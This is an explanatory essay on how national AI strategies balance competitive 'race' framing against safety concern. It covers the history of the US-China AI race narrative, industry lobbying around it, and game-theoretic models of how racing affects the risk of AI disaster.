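# Competition and safety in national AI strategies

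## What are competitive framing and safety concern in national AI policy?

A government uses competitive framing when it presents AI policy in terms of its country's position relative to others. Safety concern is the worry that advanced AI will cause serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of control. The two often appear in the same document. The Trump administration, for example, titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and recommended in it a research programme on keeping AI systems under control. Competition and safety can also conflict, because safety testing may delay a model's release.

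### Strategies, frames and agendas

A national AI strategy is a government's published statement of its aims for AI and how it will pursue them. According to *Missing Persons*, a paper on public consultation, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) says such strategies set out how a government sees AI's role in the country and its contribution to social and economic development. Most writers regard Canada's strategy, published in 2017, as the first. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, counted 68 countries with a strategy by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025. One example is *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, which groups its proposals under innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. In the full sense, a strategy also includes the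 budgets, public bodies and laws that carry the document out.

A frame is a choice about what kind of problem something is. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong language model in January 2025, Senator Chuck Schumer told the US Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) uses the episode to show how readily Americans take a foreign product as proof that their country is falling behind. Schumer could have described the same release as cheap software for American firms, or as a powerful model that anyone could download and misuse. Each description identifies a real aspect of the release and leads to different legislation.

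The policy agenda is the short list of problems that officials are seriously working on at a given time. Summits make such lists visible because leaders have only a few hours together. AI was on the list in November 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen and, according to Liu and Widder, to continue an existing dialogue on AI. Political scientists have theories about how problems reach the agenda. A frame can help a problem get there, and it also influences which ministry takes charge.

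### Three competitive frames

Officials who talk about competition in AI may have any of three contests in mind, and "winning" means something different in each.

Economic competitiveness is the mildest form of competitive framing. A government fears that its firms will be less productive than foreign ones, or that investment and skilled people will go elsewhere. Winning means doing better than comparable countries on such measures year after year, with no end point. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in a footnote to *Against racing to AGI* that a race needs a clearly defined goal state, and that "there is no GDP race". Two countries can both do well. A country that adopts AI two years late loses some growth but can still catch up.

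A race to a decisive capability is a contest of another kind. The prize is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and winning means getting there first. This is race framing, the stronger form of competitive framing, in which there is a winner, a loser and a cost to any delay. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose such a race, but they reconstruct the case for it with some care, from four assumptions:

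- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to permit complete world domination.
- A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Some rival is already racing, or is likely to.

Anyone who accepts all four will find it hard to defend any rule that slows the leading laboratories. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

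Much of the case for racing to AGI depends on whether a lead would last. RAND, an American research organisation, describes two views. In the first, AGI transforms the economy, but rivals invest, imitate and catch up, so early advantages erode at an uncertain speed. In the second, the leader can entrench its position permanently. If the first view is right, the race is a high-stakes form of economic competition, and a country that comes second can recover.

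The remaining frame is a contest to spread one's own technology across the world, often called diffusion. (Economists use the same word for the spread of AI through a single economy.) Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said at a conference in September 2025 that "the metric is market share". Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reports that he meant the whole "stack" of chips, models and applications. According to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025), Krishnan's superior David Sacks had said in Pittsburgh in July that if American companies held about 80% of the market in five years, "it means we won". A country could reach AGI a few months late and still win on this measure if its products were cheaper or easier to get. Krishnan suggested measuring market share by counting the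 tokens, or units of text, that models process, but Axios noted that this would be hard to do for Chinese systems.

People switch between these frames, sometimes within a few lines. At the start of the American plan, as quoted by Asia Times, the White House declared that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits as a result. This describes a competition over diffusion, but the next sentence compares it to the space race, which had a finish line.

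The choice of frame matters for policy, and the sale of American chips to China is probably the clearest case. For someone who believes in a race to AGI, the sale gives a rival a scarce input. But even people who agree on the frame can disagree about the policy. At the conference where Krishnan spoke, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued on grounds of market share that the chips can improve Chinese models, so selling them is self-defeating for a country that wants the world to use its own stack. Krishnan countered, also on grounds of market share, that the sales take revenue from Chinese companies such as Huawei and slow their progress.

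Kahl and Mitre make finer divisions in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, counting five races between the United States and China. Three correspond roughly to the frames above. The other two are a race to put AI to use in armed forces and intelligence agencies, and a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both countries should want to avoid. Andrew Lohn raises a more basic difficulty in *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Better AI has to produce a specific advantage over a competitor, and that advantage then has to produce something worth having, such as profit or military victory, while the competitor tries to prevent it. Either step can fail, and governments that announce they will win the AI race have usually said very little about either.

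### What counts as safety concern

Safety concern is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and covers three routes to serious harm. In an accident, a system fails in a way nobody intended, such as when software that balances a power grid meets conditions its makers never tested. In misuse, the system works as asked but the user wants to do harm; Kahl and Mitre mention pathogen design and devastating cyberattacks. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the system. These risks need different remedies. For example, training a model to follow its user's wishes more faithfully should reduce the risk of losing control of it, but does nothing to stop a user who wants to make a weapon.

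Bias, privacy, lost jobs and online harm are separate concerns, but they are no smaller, and far more people have already experienced them. They arise mainly from the ordinary use of AI, and governments usually deal with them through other bodies of law. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns from historical administrative records and repeats the discrimination in them. It proposes that a responsible institution specify who reviews the output and who can override it, and give the affected person an explanation and a way to challenge the result. Appeals procedures and laboratory tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon address different harms, so neither can substitute for the other.

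Governments do separate the two groups. The American plan instructs the government to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks, but it also provides for more research on evaluating and controlling models. The full text is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI policy documents.

State security is another separate concern, involving hostile actors who threaten a country, its armed forces or its secrets. Engineers distinguish fairly clearly between safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, borrows a short version of the distinction from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in which safety is about harm the system may do to its surroundings and security is about harm the surroundings may do to the system. By this definition, the theft of a model is a security problem, whoever the thief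 is.

Misuse is hard to classify. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) proposes dividing the field by intent, with deliberate attacks under security and unintended failures under safety. People who work on frontier risks commonly count both as safety. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it matters in practice because misuse by terrorists or foreign hackers is the part of safety concern that a defence ministry immediately recognises as its responsibility.

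### Why "safety" can mean any of these

In ordinary English, anything that might hurt someone is a safety matter, so a minister can correctly use the word for deepfakes, job losses or stolen military secrets. No settled technical definition rules these uses out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that the related term "AI security" has also broadened. It now covers protecting model files, using AI in cyber defence and containing malicious AI agents, and some people stretch it to a country's whole national security strategy. The problem is worse in Chinese, where one word, *anquan*, means both safety and security. Zhao thinks this overlap leads even engineers to confuse different kinds of risk.

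The vagueness of "safety" is also useful. Hardly anyone campaigns against safety, so a broad promise of it can unite people who want different things, and an official can later move money from one aim to another without breaking the promise. The British government founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, as its emphasis moved towards crime and national security.

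Safety work can also continue after a government stops using the term. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans*, a comparison of the American and Chinese plans of 2025, found no mention of "AI safety" in the American one. Similar concerns appeared under other names, such as "interpretability, control, and robustness". How often the term appears is therefore weak evidence of what a government cares about.

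### Four signs of a government's priorities

Better evidence comes from reading a government's documents alongside what it funds, which institutions it builds and with what powers, and what it makes legally binding. Prabhakar and colleagues similarly argue that national AI policy is a portfolio of instruments that are not interchangeable. For example, voluntary guidance may describe a practice in more detail than any statute but carry no penalty for a company that ignores it.

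Documents are the easiest sign of a government's priorities to collect and the easiest to fake. Brookings' *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries* compares them to the claims of a used-car seller, who may praise a car but refuse to give a warranty on it. The paper classifies statements in a plan by whether the government meant to reveal the information and whether it is true. Some disclosures are accidental, as when a country's plan to spend heavily on infrastructure reveals that it thinks its infrastructure is poor.

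Spending is harder to fake than statements, but a small safety budget does not by itself show indifference, because testing a model costs far less than building a data centre. Whether the budget is rising or falling, and whether it is enough for the task the government has set, are more informative than its size.

Institutions are best judged by their powers. Britain's institute tests frontier models, but according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) it cannot compel a company to disclose anything, require changes to a model or block a release. A minister created it without legislation.

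Binding law is the most politically difficult commitment, since a government usually has to overcome opposition from some of the companies it binds. The European Union has a binding AI Act, while the United States has no comprehensive federal statute. But some AI laws are weaker commitments than others. Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in 2025, relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies.

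Suppose a country publishes a strategy called *Safe AI for Everyone*, with safety as its first priority. It then budgets 2 billion crowns: 1.5 billion for data centres, 460 million for grants to companies, and 40 million, or 2%, for a new safety institute. The institute may test a model only if the developer agrees, and it cannot delay a release. The only AI law parliament passes that year speeds up building permits for data centres.

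Velmark's documents put safety first, but the other three signs point to economic competitiveness. The institute's lack of power is more damning than the 2%, because 40 million crowns might pay for plenty of testing, but nothing has to happen when a model fails a test. If parliament made testing compulsory the next year and let the institute block a dangerous release, Velmark's priorities would have shifted a good deal, though the budget might barely change. None of this proves insincerity, since the officials who drafted the strategy may have meant what they wrote and lost the argument with the finance ministry.

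### Four relations between competition and safety

Concern about competition can displace concern about safety, on the reasoning that rules slow a country down when it has no time to spare. At Davos in January 2026, David Sacks said that with 1,200 different state AI laws "we could lose the AI race" (Fortune, 2026). In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat leading American systems on several benchmarks, and Sacks again warned of losing. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported the warning alongside his pitch for a hands-off approach to regulation. The argument can also be made without a race to AGI. In a collection of essays from the AI Now Institute, Max von Thun describes how France, Germany and Italy resisted strict European rules for large general-purpose models, arguing that the rules would make it harder for Europe to compete.

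Competition can also redefine safety as security. The government still tests models, but for threats that an enemy or a criminal might pose. Political scientists use the term securitisation for presenting an issue as a threat to national security in order to justify unusual measures. The American plan justifies research on understanding and controlling AI partly on the grounds that the armed forces cannot rely on systems whose behaviour nobody can predict. Some safety work gains money and access as a result, but work on accidents that involve no adversary may lose priority. *Position* (2026), a paper on verifying safety claims, cites the renaming of the British institute and the replacement of its American counterpart as signs of a common drift, while granting that each change had its own cause.

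A government can instead present safety as a way to compete. Buyers avoid products they distrust, so good standards should help a country sell its AI. The White House made a version of this argument in 2025, when it listed distrust and the lack of clear risk standards among the reasons that American hospitals and other large organisations were slow to adopt AI. The European Commission has long promoted its AI Act partly as a way to set the rules of the global market. The argument persuades ministers who would never fund safety for its own sake, but it only justifies safety measures that customers will pay for. A hospital will pay for a system that makes fewer errors, but it has much less reason to pay for protection against a loss of control that would mostly harm other people.

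Governments may also pursue competition and safety separately, with different officials, budgets and timetables, and without using either as an argument about the other. Kahl and Mitre recommend something close to this when they urge Washington to compete intensely with Beijing but still share information with it about AI accidents, much as the United States and the Soviet Union built guardrails around their nuclear rivalry. A rough test is what would happen to the safety programme if the foreign rival gave up. A separate programme would carry on much as before, while one that officials had justified by the rivalry would need a new justification. The answer may differ between programmes, since a single government can show all four relations at once.

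## Where did the idea of a national AI race come from, and how accurate is it?

The rival in most of these arguments is China, and the American fear of losing an AI race to it dates from 2017. On 20 July that year the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Its targets were for Chinese AI to keep pace with the most advanced in the world by 2020 and lead in some technologies by 2025, and for China to be the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030.

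In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of China's AI plan, the State Council sounds less confident than its headline goal suggests. It called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted a "first-mover advantage", but it also wrote that developed countries had already made AI a national strategy and that China lagged behind them in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Several of its targets were financial, such as a core AI industry worth over 1 trillion yuan by 2030.

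Americans mostly noticed the 2030 target date in China's AI plan. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, called the goal "attention-grabbing" but noted that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS went further in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, describing a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

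Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. The commission published its final report in 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and his vice chair, Work, wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They wanted the country to win, and asked for $40 billion for research, perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, a new White House council and a digital academy to train civil servants. They also called the competition one of values, citing China's use of AI for surveillance and repression. The letter does not mention AGI. Schmidt and Work had in mind a long contest over talent, chips and military adoption, with no single endpoint.

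The commissioners included the chief executive of Oracle, the incoming chief executive of Amazon and senior scientists from Microsoft and Google. The Microsoft and Google scientists abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report on how to maintain*. The commission's findings may still have been right, but with so many members from companies that supply AI, it was always likely to conclude that the government should buy more of it.

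### The race acquires a finish line

Over the next three years the contest narrowed to AGI. Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, describes how people in Washington worried in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI in general. They then began to worry about what China in particular might do if it reached AGI first. Partly because of this worry, the Biden administration introduced limits on chip exports in October 2022.

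The leading AI companies changed their message too. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, contrasts their early talk of benefits for all humanity with their later warnings about an adversary. In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, still described AI as a project for everyone, but in 2024 he presented it in the *Washington Post* as a contest between nations. Werner grants that rapid technical progress explains some of the shift, since shared benefits are easier to promise while the dangers look distant.

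Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest version of the argument in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He started from the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed a large Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost 292 people. He argued that AI far more capable than humans would do decades of military research in a few years. He concluded that a lead of one to three years in such AI could be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq, and might even allow a country to disable an enemy's nuclear weapons.

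Aschenbrenner thought China could catch up by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing the algorithms. He also argued that staying well ahead in the race mattered for safety, because a country with a two-year lead could pause for six months to make its systems controllable, which a two-month lead would not allow.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic reached a similar conclusion that October in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He proposed an "entente strategy", in which allied democracies would advance quickly, keep key chips from their rivals, and use the resulting economic and military strength to draw other countries to their side.

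People who repeat the argument of Aschenbrenner's essay often leave out a condition. He described what would happen "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", so he did not think the Chinese Communist Party had done so yet. He recommended acting as though a full Chinese effort were coming, because he expected the Party to notice as the technology improved. This forecast about Chinese policy may have been reasonable. But when a US congressional commission called that November for a programme "dedicated to racing to" AGI, many Americans already treated the race as a fact.

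### How companies have used the race

Companies were warning officials about China well before 2024. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

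Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook used competition with China to argue against regulation. In 2018 he testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. If Congress restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, he said, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) found that the same argument was also being used against antitrust action and privacy rules, and in favour of state support for large AI developers.

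Opponents of California's SB 1047 used the idea of a national AI race to argue against required safety testing. The 2024 bill would have made companies test their most powerful models before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

In 2025 the White House invited comments on its forthcoming AI plan. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and the company cited the rivalry in every policy proposal. It wanted faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and freedom to train models on copyrighted material. Beating China is at least a relevant reason to build data centres faster. It is a weaker reason to allow training on copyrighted material, where the question is what AI companies owe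 American authors, though OpenAI could reply that Chinese developers will use the same books without paying.

The AI industry then put money into elections. In August 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it stays independent of candidates' campaigns. It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta, Facebook's parent company, set up two super PACs for state politics ahead of the 2026 elections. It also funded the American Edge Project, a group that ran advertisements about the race in 2025. Zuckerberg was still making the argument in August 2026, when he called for measures to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum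 and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

The argument is popular partly because Republicans and Democrats both accept its premise. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a May 2025 Senate hearing where the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

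Transformer, the main source for much of this lobbying record, has connections to the dispute. Its article draws on a paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher and prominent critic of the race story. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research centres that, according to the article, influenced Biden's chip policy. The article discloses both facts, and most of the statements it quotes were public.

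Companies with opposite interests in export controls cite China. Amodei said in September 2025 that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future". Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that at the same event, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD accepted controls on the most advanced chips but saw an opportunity to spread American technology around the world. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has called export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

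Each company's view of the national interest fits its business. AMD and Nvidia sell chips, while Anthropic buys them and competes with Chinese models. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, may well be sincere, since he has warned about authoritarian AI for years, and the chipmakers may be too. But people can use "we must beat China" to argue either for selling China chips or for withholding them, so that premise alone cannot settle which policy is better.

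### Talking about a race and being in one

Companies profit from the race story, which is a reason to check it but does not make it false. An early paper, *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), is still the most useful starting point. It separated the risks of race rhetoric from the risks of an actual race. An actual race could lead developers to cut corners on safety, or make conflict more likely. Rhetoric can do damage even if nobody is racing, because people who believe in a race may reject precautions and avoid cooperation. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the rhetoric reflected real changes, including China's new ambitions and competition between companies for scarce researchers.

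The White House's AI plan, published in July 2025, opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. At a meeting in Shanghai later that month, Samm Sacks heard a Chinese participant say that this sentence made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

Rhetoric can also cause the race it describes. Werner points out that when American executives warn Washington of permanent subjugation to whoever gets AGI first, Beijing can hear them too. If Chinese leaders believed the warning, they would have good reason to speed up, or to try to stop American development. Their response would then confirm the Americans' fears. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, raises the same concern. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* summarizes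 the contributors' view that the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh had gone further, calling the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". Rendall and colleagues quote him describing the story as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue that China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and that most of their influential advisers doubt current methods will produce it soon. They say American companies are racing each other to AGI and using the prospect of Chinese AGI as a justification.

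The historian Niall Ferguson disagrees. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers.

### Is the race a fiction?

Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is narrower than the phrase "dangerous fiction" suggests. He and Loke deny only that China is racing to AGI, and they say that competition and rivalry between the two countries are inevitable for now. Much of the evidence cited against him therefore concerns this general rivalry rather than a race to AGI.

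The Chinese State Council's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 mainly supports the frame of economic competitiveness. The council measured progress largely by the size and quality of Chinese industry, and it did not claim that whoever led in 2030 would stay ahead permanently.

China's military plans are harder to classify. In the 2017 plan, the State Council called for civilian and military researchers to share AI technology with each other, and Kahl and Mitre think this policy gives China a structural advantage in turning commercial AI into military capability. The policy is good evidence of military rivalry, which Kahl and Mitre count as a separate race. Of the three competitive frames, it fits the race to a decisive capability, but only for someone who already believes that a lead in military AI would be decisive. Otherwise it resembles how armies have long competed over aircraft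 and missiles.

The evidence for a contest over diffusion is strong, and Chinese companies are doing well in it. Kyle Chan of Brookings reports in *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. Most of the leading Chinese models are free to download and modify. The American company Airbnb relies heavily on one of them, Alibaba's Qwen, for customer service, and Airbnb's chief executive called it "fast and cheap".

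American AI companies attribute this success to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This gives a developer some of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of large-scale "distillation attacks", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar attacks, according to Chan's Brookings article. In April 2026 a House committee held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge".

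Chan thinks distillation is probably only part of the explanation, because the method has limits and Chinese laboratories publish real innovations that American AI leaders recognise. Kimi K3's wins over American models in July are also hard to explain by copying alone.

Even if Chan is wrong about that, the accusations mostly support the economic and diffusion frames. Distillation lets a developer make a competitive product cheaply, but it is a poor way to reach AGI first because it requires someone else's stronger model to learn from. If anything, large-scale distillation weakens the case for racing, since it suggests a technical lead will not last. Americans who believe in the race can answer that this is a reason to guard the models better.

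Chinese policy documents give some reason to doubt that China is racing to build AGI. AI+, the government's main programme for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government committed only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term is also closer to "general-purpose" AI and less suggestive of a historic threshold. Chan (2026) told the House committee in April that achieving AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. The policy documents are weak evidence by themselves, because a government with a secret crash programme would not announce it in a five-year plan.

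Spending is better evidence. By early 2026, when Chan wrote for Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion in total, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But American export controls prevent Chinese companies from buying the best chips, which partly explains the gap.

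Beijing's decisions about chips are more revealing. When the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, the Chinese government limited imports of it to protect domestic chipmakers. A government that believed AGI was close and would decide the future of the world would probably have taken every chip on offer, though China might also have been preparing for a longer race in which it could not depend on American suppliers. Rendall and colleagues take Washington's willingness to sell the H200 as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced either.

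The best evidence on the other side concerns Chinese developers and state research. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, both talk openly about AGI. Researchers at CSET argue that China has "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI" and is backing several routes to it, including large language models, systems modelled on the brain, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world through robots and other machines. Several leading Chinese scientists think the embodied route is the most promising. If they are right, comparisons of data-centre spending measure China's effort on only one route, and factory robots that look like ordinary industrial policy may be part of that effort.

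CSET's evidence counts strongly against the claim that China has no interest in AGI. It is weaker support for the claim that China is racing, because a country can pursue a technology for decades without believing that the first to reach it wins everything. "Fiction" therefore seems roughly fair for the claim that Beijing is sprinting towards AGI to gain a decisive advantage, but wrong for the wider claim that the two countries are competing hard over AI. Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, and the advances of 2026 have given Chinese leaders more reason to reconsider. One sign would be a decision to pool the country's scarce chips in a single national project, but as of May 2026, Transformer had found no concerted move in that direction.

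## Does racing lead governments to accept more risk?

Strong competition over AI may make two countries less careful even if neither is racing to build AGI. The usual explanation is that safety work takes time, and a government that fears losing will allow less time for it. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models that show when this explanation holds, but there is much less direct evidence about governments.

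### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

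Each team has an "enmity", e, which measures how much it dislikes losing to a rival. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working system, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by d and chooses a safety level s. The follower can respond in two ways:

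- It can concede. The leader's system works with probability s, and the follower then gets 1 − e, so conceding is worth s(1 − e).
- It can overtake. Because it starts d behind, it has to choose a safety level just below s − d. It then wins, and its own system works with roughly that probability, so overtaking is worth about s − d.

Overtaking is worthwhile when s − d is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without losing the race is therefore d/e, or 1 if d/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same bound. Choosing a lower level would add risk without benefiting the leader.

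| Leader's advantage (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

In the first row, the follower gets nothing by conceding, so it will take any chance of winning, however dangerous. In the second row, conceding and overtaking are each worth 0.3 to the follower, which is just enough to keep it from cutting its precautions further. Doubling the leader's advantage then removes the danger.

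The size of e depends on what kind of contest a government thinks it is in. In ordinary economic competition e should be small, because a country that comes second still benefits from AI that works. In a race to a decisive capability it is close to 1. So if officials or companies persuade a government that coming second would be disastrous, the model predicts less safety even though the technology has not changed.

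### Why knowing more about a rival can raise the risk

In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, better information often makes a race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1, and each team's capability equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42% if each knows both.

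A team that knows nothing about either side's capabilities has an even chance of winning without cutting corners, and cutting them would risk disaster in races it would have won anyway. Once capabilities are public, two teams may discover that they are nearly level and that a small cut in safety could decide the race. The capability gap (d) is then close to 0, and so is the level of safety (s). Teams that discover they are far apart have less reason to cut corners, but here they were already taking full precautions, so the information adds no safety to offset what is lost when teams are level.

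This result has exceptions. When enmity is low and cutting corners gives a team a large advantage, making everything public can be safer than each team knowing only about itself.

The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. When they reduced luck to zero, they got the same d/e bound. They found that when luck plays a larger role, public information is usually safer than private information, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. Public information is more dangerous only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race, which they expect when a technology is an iteration of an existing one. That may describe frontier AI, where companies have made much of their progress by applying more computing power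 to known methods.

### When safer technology leads to bolder choices

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that decide whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. They find that investment in safety can raise risk because it encourages states to deploy less mature systems sooner, according to Hatz's summary in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

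Partial progress in safety research can raise the chance of disaster if it leads a government to deploy a more dangerous system. Suppose a government can deploy a modest military AI system with a 5% chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 30% chance, and it chooses the modest one. Researchers then reduce the powerful system's risk to 15%. The government finds this acceptable and deploys the powerful system instead, which triples the chance of disaster. If the researchers had reduced the risk to 3%, the switch would have made everyone safer.

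Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that a race between two states that are bitter enemies can be more dangerous when one is slightly behind than when they are level. The state that is behind may gamble on a risky technology because it has no other way to win. In that case, the shared risk falls if it catches up.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a similar but weaker effect among companies. In this model, three laboratories divide their computing power between customers, capability research and safety research, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. When Gan raises every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25%, they race faster, increasing capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to about 54%. Gan took the initial 75% risk from a published scenario and does not offer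 it as an estimate, so the direction of the change matters more than its size. Gan concludes that safety audits, such as those in the voluntary accord that six American companies signed in September 2026, can reduce risk without slowing the race.

The two results are compatible because a government choosing between a few distinct systems can jump from a safe one to a dangerous one, while Gan's laboratories adjust in small steps. Both results suggest that a government should watch how developers use the extra safety, but neither is an argument against safety research.

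### When shared danger holds competitors back

Racing is not inevitable in these models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at its own steady pace. Both firms are in danger whenever the leader's capabilities run ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is small, they race for ever. If it is large, the only lasting outcome is restraint, in which the leader moves a certain distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

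Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion about information from *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm can build up a large lead before its rival notices. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once, so they can use information only to decide how hard to push. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching and responding, so information helps them catch a rival that abandons restraint. Because governments deal with each other for decades, their situation seems closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model.

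Other models differ on how much shared danger discourages racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues that self-interest alone could move two countries towards a moratorium. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, the players deploy early however large the catastrophe would be. The outcome depends largely on what each side expects the other to do, because a government that is sure its rival will deploy anyway gains little safety by waiting.

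### What the models leave out

In most of these models, a single actor decides how careful to be. A real country has a government, competing companies, courts and voters. Its government may want more safety than its companies do, and it can impose a rule on all of them at once so that none loses ground to a domestic rival. Some models include part of this. Emery-Xu and colleagues vary the type of regime, and *To regulate or not* (2019) uses a model of how behaviour spreads among developers to examine when a regulator should step in. But none of them represents the arguments between ministries, companies and legislators that decide what a government does, or a dispute over whether the danger is real.

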